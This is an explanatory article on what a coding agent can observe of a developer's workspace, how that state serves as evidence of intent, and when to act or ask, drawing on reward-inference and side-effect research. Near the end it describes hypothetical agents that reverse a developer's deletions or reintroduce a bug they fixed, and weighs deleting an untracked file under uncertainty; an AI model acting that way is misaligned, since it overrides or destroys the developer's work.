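# Workspace State as Evidence of What a Developer Wants from a Coding Agent

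## What a coding agent can see of a developer's workspace

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. Developers use coding agents to repair bugs, add features and tidy existing code, and they usually start one by typing a short instruction into a terminal or a chat panel beside their code. The instruction often leaves out details the agent needs, such as which file or bug the developer means and how far the change should reach. The developer may not think to type these details because they seem obvious from what is on the screen.

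An agent can fill some of these gaps from workspace state, which is everything about the project and editor that it can observe when it receives a request. It can use this state to infer the developer's intent, meaning the outcome the developer wants from the current request, including what the agent should leave alone. How much it can infer depends first on what reaches the model, which varies a good deal between agents. If a developer gives two agents the same request about the same project, they can start with quite different information about it.

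### Model and harness

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. Some of its text is requests to use tools, and a program called the harness assembles the model's prompt, runs the tools and returns the results. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, separate three layers of software in each step. The model picks an action, such as running the tests. The harness checks the action against the user's permissions and passes it on, and the operating system runs it as an ordinary process. The output ("2 failed, 14 passed", in the slides' example) then joins the model's context, the text it uses to pick the next action. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and answers. One complete run, from request to final answer, is called a rollout.

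In another example from the slides, a developer types one request to fix the handling of empty queries, and the agent runs six commands: a text search, the relevant tests, a comparison of one file with its last saved version, a style checker, a type checker and the whole test suite. Each command returns a piece of workspace state, so much of the information an agent has depends on which commands its model chooses.

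The harness also affects performance. According to the slides, the software company LangChain raised one model's score on a set of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. One of the changes was to supply a map of the environment at startup. The largest part of the gain, according to the slides, came from another change, a rule that the model must run its code before declaring the work finished, so the result does not show how much the map contributed.

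### State in the editor

The editor layer of workspace state consists of what the developer has open or on screen. Open files are those with a tab in the editor, and the active file is the one in front. The cursor marks where the next typed character will go, the selection is any text the developer has highlighted, and the visible range is the lines on display. Error markers, or diagnostics, are the underlines and list entries that an editor shows when a type checker, style checker or compiler finds a problem.

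The editor buffer is the text of a file as held in the editor, which may differ from the file on disk until the developer saves it. If a developer has changed a line without saving, an agent that reads the disk gets the old line, and any test it runs uses the old line too. The developer and the agent are then discussing different versions of the file.

### State in the repository

Most software projects use Git, a program that records the history of a set of files as commits. Each commit is a saved version of the project with a message, an author and a date. The working tree is the set of project files currently on disk, and it can differ from the latest commit in several ways at once.

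A new file in the project folder is untracked until the developer runs `git add`, which tells Git to record it. Later edits to the file are unstaged until the developer runs `git add` again, which copies them into the staging area, a holding place for the next commit. One file can have both staged and unstaged edits. Both kinds are uncommitted changes, meaning edits to tracked files that haven't been saved in a commit. Ignored files are untracked files whose names match a pattern in the project's settings. They are typically build output and downloaded libraries, but can also include local databases and files of passwords.

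A stash is a set of uncommitted changes that the developer has saved and removed from the working tree with `git stash`. A branch is a named line of commits, and developers commonly create one for each piece of work and name it after that work. A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a server such as GitHub, that the developer exchanges commits with.

An agent can read all of this with ordinary commands, each of which has gaps.

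| State | Command | What the output leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|
| Current branch, changed and untracked files | `git status` | The content of the changes, ignored files, stashes |
| Unstaged edits | `git diff` | Staged edits and untracked files |
| Staged edits | `git diff --staged` | Unstaged edits and untracked files |
| Ignored files | `git status --ignored` | Their content |
| Stashes | `git stash list` | The changes inside each stash |
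| Commits | `git log` | Commits that are only on other branches |
| Branches | `git branch` | Branches that exist only on a remote |
| Remotes | `git remote -v` | Whether the remote has newer commits |

None of these commands gives the reason for an uncommitted edit. Git records an author and a date for each commit, but not for uncommitted changes. A file's modification time shows when it was last written to, but not whether the developer, an automatic formatter or another agent did it.

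### How state reaches the model

Workspace state reaches the model in two main ways. The harness can put state such as a list of open files or the output of `git status` in the prompt before the model starts, or the model can fetch it by calling a tool. The model doesn't have to look for state that is already in the prompt, but that state takes up space even when the task doesn't need it. Fetched state is current when it arrives, but the model has to run the command to get it. Developers can also attach things by hand, for instance by naming a file in the request.

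*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. It examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each fixed at one version. Rombaut suggests that the most basic difference between them may be who controls the loop. At one end is Aider, whose model has no tools to call and can't open files itself, so the user chooses which files to give it. At the other end, nine of the 13 agents give the model full control over which tools to use and where to look. In the remaining three, the harness fixes the order of the stages and the model makes choices within each stage.

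Eight of the 13 open-source agents find relevant code by letting the model run general search commands such as `grep` and `find`, and their harnesses do not analyze the code themselves. One of the eight, mini-swe-agent, has only one tool, the command line. Aider instead builds a ranked map of the project in advance. It gives a file 50 times the usual weight if the user has added it to the chat, and a name 10 times if it has come up in the conversation. Aider's designers have therefore set how much adding a file should count, though users send that signal on purpose.

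Only one of the 13 agents, Cline, runs inside an editor. Rombaut argues that this gives it context that terminal agents cannot obtain. Writing `@problems` in a message to Cline attaches the errors and warnings the editor is displaying, and `@terminal` attaches the output of the editor's terminal panel. These features work only in Visual Studio Code. Rombaut's sample leaves out Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub's Copilot Workspace because their source code was not open to inspection, so the count of one in 13 is weak evidence of how common editor-based agents are in daily use.

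The editor and the terminal are also less separate than the taxonomy makes them. Gemini CLI's *IDE Integration* describes an extension that passes open files, cursor position and selected text from the editor to Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent and one of the 13. According to a specification for building such extensions for other editors (Gemini CLI, 2025), the extension sends a notification whenever the developer opens, closes or focuses a file, moves the cursor or changes the selection. Before anything goes to the model, the harness sorts the files by when the developer last focused them, keeps at most ten, and cuts the selected text to 16 kilobytes. Only the most recently focused file keeps its cursor position and selection.

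That message contains no error markers, and Rombaut's distinction holds up on this point. A terminal agent can often produce a substitute by running the type checker itself, as in the lecture slides, but this checks the files on disk, not the editor's buffers.

Agents need a separate way to read editor buffers, which can hold unsaved changes. The Agent Client Protocol is an open standard for exchanging messages between editors and coding agents. Under the *File System* rules in its first version, an agent can request a file's text from the editor, including unsaved changes, if the editor has announced that it supports this. Agents do not always use this option. In *ACP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor's agent read a file directly from disk in a test, even though the user had offered it this service. The protocol's second version drops the service. The protocol's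 migration guide explains that few implementations used the interfaces that were removed, and it advises editors to provide such tools by other means. The guide also says that programs supporting only the first version will probably stay common for some time.

Some makers deliberately give the model less context at the start and let it fetch the rest. Katz's *Dynamic context discovery* reports that this has worked well for Cursor, a company whose code editor has a built-in agent. Katz argues that a shorter prompt lowers cost because it uses fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and improves quality because it contains less that might be confusing or contradictory. Cursor now writes the output of the editor's terminal panels to files, so that when a developer asks why a command failed, the agent can search the log. This is a maker's account of its own product, and the one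 saving it quantifies, 46.9% of tokens in the runs concerned, comes from loading tool descriptions on demand, not from changing how workspace state reaches the model.

### Snapshots, event streams and stale state

Workspace state can be a snapshot of the workspace at one moment or a stream of events in which the editor reports each change as it happens. A snapshot might list three open files, while a stream could also show that the developer opened one of them this morning and has not returned to it, and has spent the past five minutes switching between the other two.

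*Next Edit Suggestions*, anna239's February 2026 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, sets out a common way for editors to send information to programs that predict a developer's next edit. It has separate events for opening and focusing a file. The opening event fires once, when the developer first opens the file, and carries its full text. The focusing event fires every time the developer switches to the file, even if it is already open, and carries the cursor position and the visible range. A program that receives both events can distinguish a file the developer keeps returning to from one that is merely open.

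Under the same proposal, an editor could instead attach context to each prediction request. The context could include the open files and when each last had focus, the selection, recent edits, error markers, and a timed list of single actions such as typing a character or moving the cursor. anna239 offers both options because each has a drawback. An editor that only attaches context must send large amounts of text with every request, even when nothing has changed. Sending only events requires every agent to keep a running record of the editor's state, which is a lot to require of a simple agent.

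The scheme never became part of the standard. According to the Agent Client Protocol's log of proposals, its maintainers removed the scheme, including its document events, from both versions of the protocol because work on it had stopped. Even if it had been adopted, it would not have directly helped an agent that takes typed requests, because the proposal kept prediction sessions separate from chat sessions and shared no context between them.

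Terminal agents with an editor link tend to combine the two forms. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI /ide Context Injection* (2026), a background task in OpenAI's Codex CLI stays connected to the editor and updates a store of editor state, and the harness attaches the latest version to each prompt. The harness therefore receives a stream, but the model receives a snapshot that omits most of the history, including how long the developer spent in each file and what they did there.

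The harness's snapshot of the workspace can become out of date during a rollout, which can last from seconds to hours. In that time the developer may save a buffer, switch branches or commit half of the changes. The agent changes the workspace too. If it runs `git status` after editing several files, the output lists its edits and the developer's without distinguishing them. Telling them apart requires a list made before the agent's first edit, so an out-of-date snapshot may still be worth keeping as a record of the workspace at the time of the request.

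Harnesses can watch for some of these changes. Cline tracks the files its model has read or modified and detects when something else has changed them, so that the model does not edit from old text. Some agents search an index of the project's code instead of the files themselves, and the index takes time to update after each edit. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) describes answers that combine text from after an edit with index entries from before it. Unlike an answer that is only out of date, such an answer describes a version of the project that never existed.

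Shi tested this by making five kinds of edit to a Go project, 30 times each, and querying his own indexing tool immediately after each edit. When the tool combined live files with the last finished index, 2 of 150 trials gave a faulty answer. In one of them, less than a millisecond after the edit, the text showed a function's new name while the list of calls still had the old one. The index had caught up about three-quarters of a second later. When the tool had to draw each answer from a single version of the project, none of 150 trials gave a faulty answer. Shi timed the queries to catch the fault, so the results show that it can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

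### A request with two readings

Suppose a developer is working on a branch called `fix/login-timeout` and types "fix the failing test" to a coding agent. Two tests fail. One checks that a login attempt times out when it should, and the other checks how the program rounds currency amounts. `auth.py` has uncommitted edits, `seed.sql` is untracked, and `payments.py` is open in the editor.

The request mentions one test, but two are failing. The developer may have seen only one failure, perhaps because the last run covered only part of the suite or the other test broke afterward. They may know about both and regard one as an old problem that someone else will fix. Or they may have used "test" loosely and want every test to pass.

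The branch name suggests that the developer is working on the login test, but they may have moved on to something else without switching branches. The edits in `auth.py` could be a half-finished fix for the login timeout, the change that broke the login test, or debugging code that the developer plans to delete. Git does not record which of these is true, and reading the edits may not settle it.

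The open file suggests otherwise. Judging by its name, `payments.py` does the rounding, and the developer may be looking at it because the rounding test has just failed. But the open file may also be incidental state, meaning workspace state that exists for reasons unrelated to the current request, such as a tab left open since yesterday or a file opened to copy its timeout handling. If the file has unsaved changes, they may already fix the code that failed the rounding test.

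The name `seed.sql` suggests data for filling a database. One of the tests might need the file, or the developer might have made it for something else. It could be disposable, or it could be an hour's work. Git has no copy of it because it is untracked.

Which of these facts the agent can see depends on its harness. An agent in a plain terminal that ran the tests and `git status` would learn of the two failures, the branch, `auth.py` and `seed.sql`, but could not know that `payments.py` was open. An agent whose harness adds editor state to the prompt would know that `payments.py` was open before taking its first step, but would learn of the edits in `auth.py` only if the harness also supplied them or the agent checked for them.

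## How the state of a workspace can be evidence of what its owner wants

An agent needs a reason to treat a branch name, an edited file and an open tab as evidence about the request. Code can represent the state of a project, but *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) points out that human intent is not itself code, and an agent can only estimate it.

The most explicit argument for using the state of a place to estimate what people want comes from research on household robots. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that when a robot starts work in a place where people have been acting, those people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want.

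The main example is a room with a vase in the middle. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase, which stands on the shortest route. Alice has been walking around this room for some time. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The intact vase therefore suggests that she has been avoiding it. The room's carpets don't show whether she likes walking on them, because they would look the same either way.

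*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) makes this argument using the example of a house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one knows not to knock it down, because somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it and wouldn't have done that without caring about it.

### The inference step by step

Shah and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It represents what Alice wants as a reward function, a formula that gives each state of the room a score. The score is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases, with unknown weights θ.

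1. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible θ a probability before the robot has looked at the room. The prior is a bell curve, and centering it on zero makes strong preferences less likely than weak ones.
2. It assumes that Alice is roughly rational. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to the exponential of that action's expected value to her. She chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, and nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational.
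3. For each θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in the state the robot sees. It needs this sum because the robot did not watch Alice and doesn't know which history took place.
4. It multiplies the prior by this sum and looks for the θ with the highest result.

If *s* is the observed state and *h* is a history that ends in it, the quantity in the last step is

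P(θ | *s*) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(*h* | θ), with the sum taken over every *h*.

An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. As an invented example, suppose she has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally quick routes, one of which breaks the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, and the vase has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of surviving all five trips. If she cares enough that the safe route is worth two units more to her, she takes it 88% of the time, and the vase has a 53% chance of surviving. An intact vase is therefore about 17 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. Surviving more trips would make the evidence stronger. If her route never went near the vase, it would survive either way and the robot would learn nothing from it.

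### What the method recovered

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds. In each, they gave the robot an instruction that left out part of what Alice wanted, and added the inferred reward to the reward the instruction specified. They compared this robot with one that followed the instruction literally, one that avoided any change to the room's features, and one that avoided making states unreachable.

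| Grid world | What the robot had to work out | Result with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | That it should not break the vase on its way to the door | Avoided the vase |
| Toy train | That the train may move but must not be broken | Avoided both vase and train |
| Apple trees | That it should pick apples, with no instruction at all | Picked apples |
| Batteries | That it may use up a battery to keep the train running | Kept the train running |
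| Room with a distant vase | That it should not break a vase far from Alice's usual route | Broke the vase |

The robot that avoided all change broke the train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. None of the three comparison robots picked apples, because a rule against changing things gives a robot no reason to start a task.

The algorithm failed with the distant vase because Alice had no reason to go near it, so the unbroken vase was weak evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm succeeded when it was not told where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely. It then considered histories in which she started at the purple door and would have had to walk around the vase.

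These demonstrations used worlds small enough for a computer to consider every possible history. The robot also knew exactly how its world worked and had a list of relevant features that the researchers wrote by hand. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) avoided considering every history by sampling likely ones backward from the observed state. They taught simulated robots to run or balance from as little as one observed state. They judged the balancing by watching videos because they had no score for it.

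### Preferences and irrationality

This inference depends heavily on the assumption that Alice is roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot justify that assumption. The paper describes a person as a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so the behavior does not rule out any reward function.

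If Alice walks around the vase every day, she may want it intact and be acting sensibly. Or she may want nothing and walk that way mechanically, or want it broken and always act against her own wishes. Watching her in more rooms does not help, because all three explanations can fit whatever she does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the odd ones either, at least when complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can build the odd explanations directly from the behavior, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account is longer because it has to include the size of each human bias. Any account also has a counterpart of about the same length in which Alice wants the opposite and plans as if her wants were reversed.

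Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the observer must bring in normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behavior looks like. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) contains a parallel result in economics. The same set of purchases can come from rational shoppers split between two opposite tastes, or from shoppers who share one moderate taste, half of whom choose irrationally.

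A coding agent can infer much of what a developer wants from a workspace by making mild assumptions. Developers usually want their programs to work, they name branches after the work they mean to do there, and they rarely spend an hour writing something they want deleted. Few people would dispute these assumptions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result is not a reason to stop using the workspace as evidence. But an agent cannot check them from the repository alone. Asking developers what they wanted is a better check, although it also assumes that they know what they wanted and report it accurately.

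A more practical worry is that the assumptions may be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyze the common mathematical models of human behavior and conclude that a very mild error in one can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational harmed the inference much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they went to a nearby reward without seeing a better one farther off. An observer who assumed foresight would conclude that the person thought the nearby reward was almost as good.

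The corresponding mistake with a workspace is to assume the developer is tidy. If developers always closed their files and switched branches when they changed tasks, an open file would be strong evidence of the current task. An agent that assumes this about a developer who leaves 40 tabs open will often be confident in a wrong guess about the task.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person more realistically, as having limited planning ability and making new plans along the way. Its method can infer goals even from actions that fail or backtrack, and was more accurate than methods that assume a noisily rational person. But it requires the actions in order, and a coding agent often receives only a snapshot of the workspace.

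### Unfinished and neglected workspaces

A workspace meets the basic condition of Shah and colleagues' argument because a developer has been acting on it. Unlike Alice's room, though, it usually contains unfinished work. Their algorithm treats the room as if Alice had finished arranging it. Applied literally to a workspace, it would infer that the developer wanted a half-written function left exactly as it is.

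*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats the observed state as a snapshot taken partway through a task. Its algorithm uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each goal, adding up the pasts that could have led to the snapshot and the futures that could lead from it to the goal. In one puzzle, a figure stands next to a green key, and both people and the algorithm infer that it is going for the key because it wants a blue gem behind a locked door. Similarly, a developer may want an unfinished edit only as a step toward something else. The algorithm's inferences matched people's judgments well in three studies, although the puzzles had far fewer possible goals than a software project does.

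Some of a workspace's state results from neglect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like the room to be. Similarly, a project's tests can fail for months because the developer is too busy to fix them. Other state is accidental, such as a file that an automatic formatter has rewritten. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent must separate what the user designed from what the user could not control, which requires knowing how each part of the state could have come about.

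Language models may be worse at this kind of inference than at following a stated preference. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 290 household preferences, such as where to put things and in what order to do chores. The strongest models planned one class of tasks with almost no errors when the preference was stated, but performance dropped sharply when models had to infer it from a few examples of a person's behavior.

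### The two failing tests in numbers

In the running example, the developer has typed "fix the failing test" while a login test and a rounding test are both failing. Each signal in the workspace has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the developer wants one test fixed than if they want the other. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent starts with the odds before seeing the signals and multiplies them by each signal's likelihood ratio.

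These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the two readings are equally likely at first. The open file, `payments.py`, favors the rounding test by only 2 to 1, because developers open files for many reasons. The branch name, `fix/login-timeout`, favors the login test by 8 to 1, and the uncommitted edits to `auth.py` favor it by 7 to 1. If the signals are independent given the developer's intent, the odds for the login test are ½ × 8 × 7, or 28 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

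The signals are probably not independent. A developer who worked on the login timeout yesterday, moved on to rounding this morning and forgot to switch branches very likely left the edits to `auth.py` in place too, because the branch and the edits both come from yesterday's work. Once the agent knows about the branch, the edits may add no further evidence. In that case, their likelihood ratio given the branch is 1, and the odds fall to ½ × 8, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

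The table shows the difference in counts. It starts with 1,000 developers who want the login test fixed and 1,000 who want the rounding test fixed. As each signal is added, only the developers whose workspaces match it remain.

| Developers remaining | Want the login test | Want the rounding test, if edits are independent of the branch | Want the rounding test, if edits come with the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
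| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On the login branch | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Also with edits to `auth.py` | 560 | 10 | 70 |
| Also with `payments.py` open | 168 | 6 | 42 |
| Odds for the login test | | 28 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

An agent that treats the signals as independent would expect to be wrong about 3% of the time, but would be wrong 20% of the time. More leftovers from the same work, such as a stash or an open copy of the login test, would raise its confidence without making it more accurate. To learn more, it needs a signal with a different cause. For instance, if the developer saved `auth.py` a minute before typing the request, the edits are less likely to be left over from yesterday. If such recent edits were twice as probable under the login reading as under the alternative, even given the branch, the odds would be 8 to 1, or 89%.

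The calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer wants both tests to pass. The branch and the edits are only weak evidence against this possibility, since someone who wants every test to pass may well have been working on the login code. Whether 80% is enough to start work depends on how much worse a wrong fix would be than asking a question.

### A test for incidental state

If a signal would be present whatever the developer wanted, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The agent can therefore test for incidental state by asking how likely the signal would be if the developer wanted something else.

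*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) connects this to effort. A vase on a busy route stays intact only if Alice takes care, so finding it intact rules out most of the things she might want. The vase would gather dust almost regardless of what she wants, so the dust is not evidence that she likes dusty vases. A tab that the editor reopens every time it starts might be the workspace equivalent of dust. If the developer does most of their work on `main`, the usual name for a project's default branch, being on that branch is also weak evidence of the current task.

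A signal supports one reading over another only if it is more likely under the first. An open `payments.py` fits the rounding test well, but a developer working on the login test might open it too, and the more often that happens, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1. The ratio also depends on the person. An open file is much better evidence for a developer who keeps one file open at a time than for one who never closes anything.

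Whether state is incidental also depends on the question. The untracked file `seed.sql` may be equally likely under both readings of the request, in which case it doesn't help in choosing a test. It still matters to whether the agent may delete it.

### What to do and what to leave alone

Shah and colleagues distinguish a person's task, such as going to a door, from the conditions the person wants to hold throughout, such as not breaking vases. Workspace state can be evidence of either, but it is usually better evidence of what to leave alone, partly because an agent can protect something without knowing what it is for. The developer probably wants to keep `seed.sql` whatever its purpose, but the agent would need to know that purpose to run the file, edit it or add it to a commit. Deleting the file would be right only if it is disposable, and its presence is little evidence of that.

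The grid-world experiments provide some support for this. The algorithm has to assume how long Alice has been acting, and Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. When the assumed time was too long, the algorithm still correctly inferred what the robot should not do, since a vase that has survived for longer is even stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it. But it became worse at inferring tasks. If Alice had picked only two apples in an assumed 100 steps, the algorithm concluded that she couldn't have wanted apples much. A coding agent often doesn't know how long a file has been in its current state either, and overestimating that time does less harm to its conclusions about what to preserve than to its conclusions about what to do.

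The request is also usually better evidence of the task than the workspace is. Developers ask for changes and seldom list what should stay the same. An agent that infers a task from the workspace may do that task instead of the one it was given, which is why Shah and colleagues doubt that robots should learn tasks from state at all. They suggest that a robot could combine the instruction with only the inferred conditions and ignore whatever task Alice was in the middle of, but they had no method for separating the conditions from the task. A coding agent can't follow this suggestion completely, because it may need the workspace to find out which test "the failing test" refers to. It can still use the workspace to interpret the request without adding tasks to it.

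A file's age can also be poor evidence that the developer values it. The distant vase survived because nobody went near it, and a stray file in a project folder may survive because nobody has thought to delete it. Signs of effort, such as carefully written content that no program would generate, are better evidence. Build output that a single command can recreate shows little effort and needs little protection.

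The agent also can't refuse to change anything, since the developer has asked for a fix. It may well have to change `auth.py`, even though the uncommitted edits there may be an unfinished repair. The signals that point to the login test are a reason to work on that file, but not to discard what the developer has already written there.

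## When to act on a guess, when to ask, and what a working undo changes

An agent that is 80% sure which test the developer means can act on its best guess, ask the developer, or do nothing.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) analyzes when to act and when to ask, using the example of LookOut, a program that scanned messages in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment.

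The user either wants this help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigns each a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The program should act when acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing. The two are equal at the threshold probability

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want help, and benefit is how much better acting is when they do. If opening an unwanted calendar window does one unit of harm and opening a wanted one brings three units of benefit, LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 25%.

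A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it also does less good than a wanted one because the user has to stop and answer it. It is therefore best to act when the probability that the user wants the action is high, do nothing when it is low, and ask when it is in between. An unwanted action bothers users more when they are concentrating on something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts. Users in a hurry lose more when help doesn't come, so the program should act at a lower probability.

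Horvitz also recommends doing less when unsure. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A coding agent that is unsure which of two tests the developer means can likewise run both and read the error messages before it edits anything.

### The threshold for acting

The developer in the running example has asked for a fix, so doing nothing would fail them under either reading. The agent can either act on its guess or ask. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *w* the minutes of the developer's time that a wrong action wastes, and *a* the minutes that asking takes. Suppose that the developer's answer settles the matter and the agent then does the right thing.

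Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, because only a wrong guess costs anything extra. Asking costs *a* whether or not the guess was right. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *w* < *a*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *a* / *w*

Suppose asking a question takes 2 minutes. If a wrong edit takes 5 minutes to undo, the agent should act without asking only when its confidence in its guess is above 1 − 2/5, or 60%. If a wrong action destroys four hours of unsaved work, the loss is 240 minutes and the threshold rises to about 99.2%. With a backup that works nine times in ten and takes 10 minutes to restore, the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 240, or 33 minutes, and the threshold falls to about 94%.

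| Result of a wrong action | Cost in minutes | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 80% | Cheaper choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edit that is easy to undo | 5 | 60% | 1 minute | Act |
| Four hours of work lost, no backup | 240 | 99.2% | 48 minutes | Ask |
| The same work, with the backup | 33 | 94% | 6.6 minutes | Ask |

Most of the 33 minutes comes from the one time in ten that the backup fails. But even with a perfect backup, restoring would still take 10 minutes, so the threshold at which acting and asking do equally well would be 80%.

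The same rule applies to programs that sort items into two classes and may decline to decide. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, Chow showed in 1970 that if declining does a fraction *c* as much harm as an error, the program should pick a class only when its probability exceeds 1 − *c*. The program doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on, so overconfidence does harm only when it pushes the estimate across the threshold. An agent that counts the branch and the edits as independent evidence estimates 97% instead of 80%. With an easily undone edit it would act either way, but with the backup it would act when it should have asked.

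Doing nothing is a better option when the developer hasn't requested the action. Suppose the agent considers deleting `seed.sql` as clutter. If it leaves the file and the developer did want it gone, they lose perhaps a minute deleting it themselves, so a 2-minute question is never worthwhile. If the file could be an hour's work with no other copy, Horvitz's formula gives a threshold of 60 / (60 + 1), so the agent should delete it only when it is at least about 98% sure the developer wants it gone.

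### Waiting for an answer that may not help

Asking also means waiting for an answer. If the developer is at lunch and an hour's delay would set them back the full 60 minutes, the threshold for risking four hours of their work falls to 75%, and an agent that is 80% sure would go ahead. But the agent can keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It finds that having other work can make it better to ask earlier, because the person may answer while the agent is busy.

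In Wang and colleagues' model, searching has diminishing returns because each failed search makes it more likely that nobody wrote the answer down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a project's issue history says which test matters, and that a search finds such a note 80% of the time if it exists. The first search succeeds 40% of the time. If it fails, the second succeeds only 13% of the time. The model also assumes that every answer to a question is correct, which favors asking.

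*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies questions about underspecified software tasks and distinguishes whether the user can answer from whether the information would help. If the developer's answer settles the matter only half the time, and the agent otherwise follows its original guess, asking prevents half as many mistakes. The threshold in the backup example then falls from 94% to about 88%. With no backup, it is still above 98%, so an agent that gets an unclear answer in that case should stop.

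*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule that covers questions with partly useful answers. For each question, a language model estimates how likely each answer is and how much that answer would improve its final choice. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Dong and colleagues tested the threshold rule on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points, one model scored 5.01 with the rule, against 3.65 for the best of the simpler strategies they had tuned. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, below the zero it would have scored by asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model's estimates were probably inaccurate. Dong and colleagues found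 those estimates less reliable for diseases than for animals. A coding agent that uses the threshold rule has the same weakness, since it also has to estimate *p*.

### Relative reachability

The cost of a wrong action depends on what the agent can undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a way to measure this without listing everything that matters to people. They compare the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. For every possible state *s*, they calculate how easily the agent could reach it from the current state and from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average loss:

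d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of states and *R* is reachability. The agent's score is its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty.

Suppose an agent can reach all ten possible states of a workspace, and `seed.sql` exists in five of them. Deleting the only copy makes those five unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the agent can restore the file from another copy, the penalty is 0, or slightly higher if the measure also counts the steps needed to reach those states.

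Some earlier measures only considered whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase was as bad as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this kind of measure with relative reachability in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. Agents with the older measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route. Because the penalty is weighed against the reward, an agent can still take an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough.

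If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one test, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A coding agent scored this way might restore a file that the developer had just deleted. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own success. In another test, an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. A coding agent might similarly fix a bug and then reintroduce it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems in these tests.

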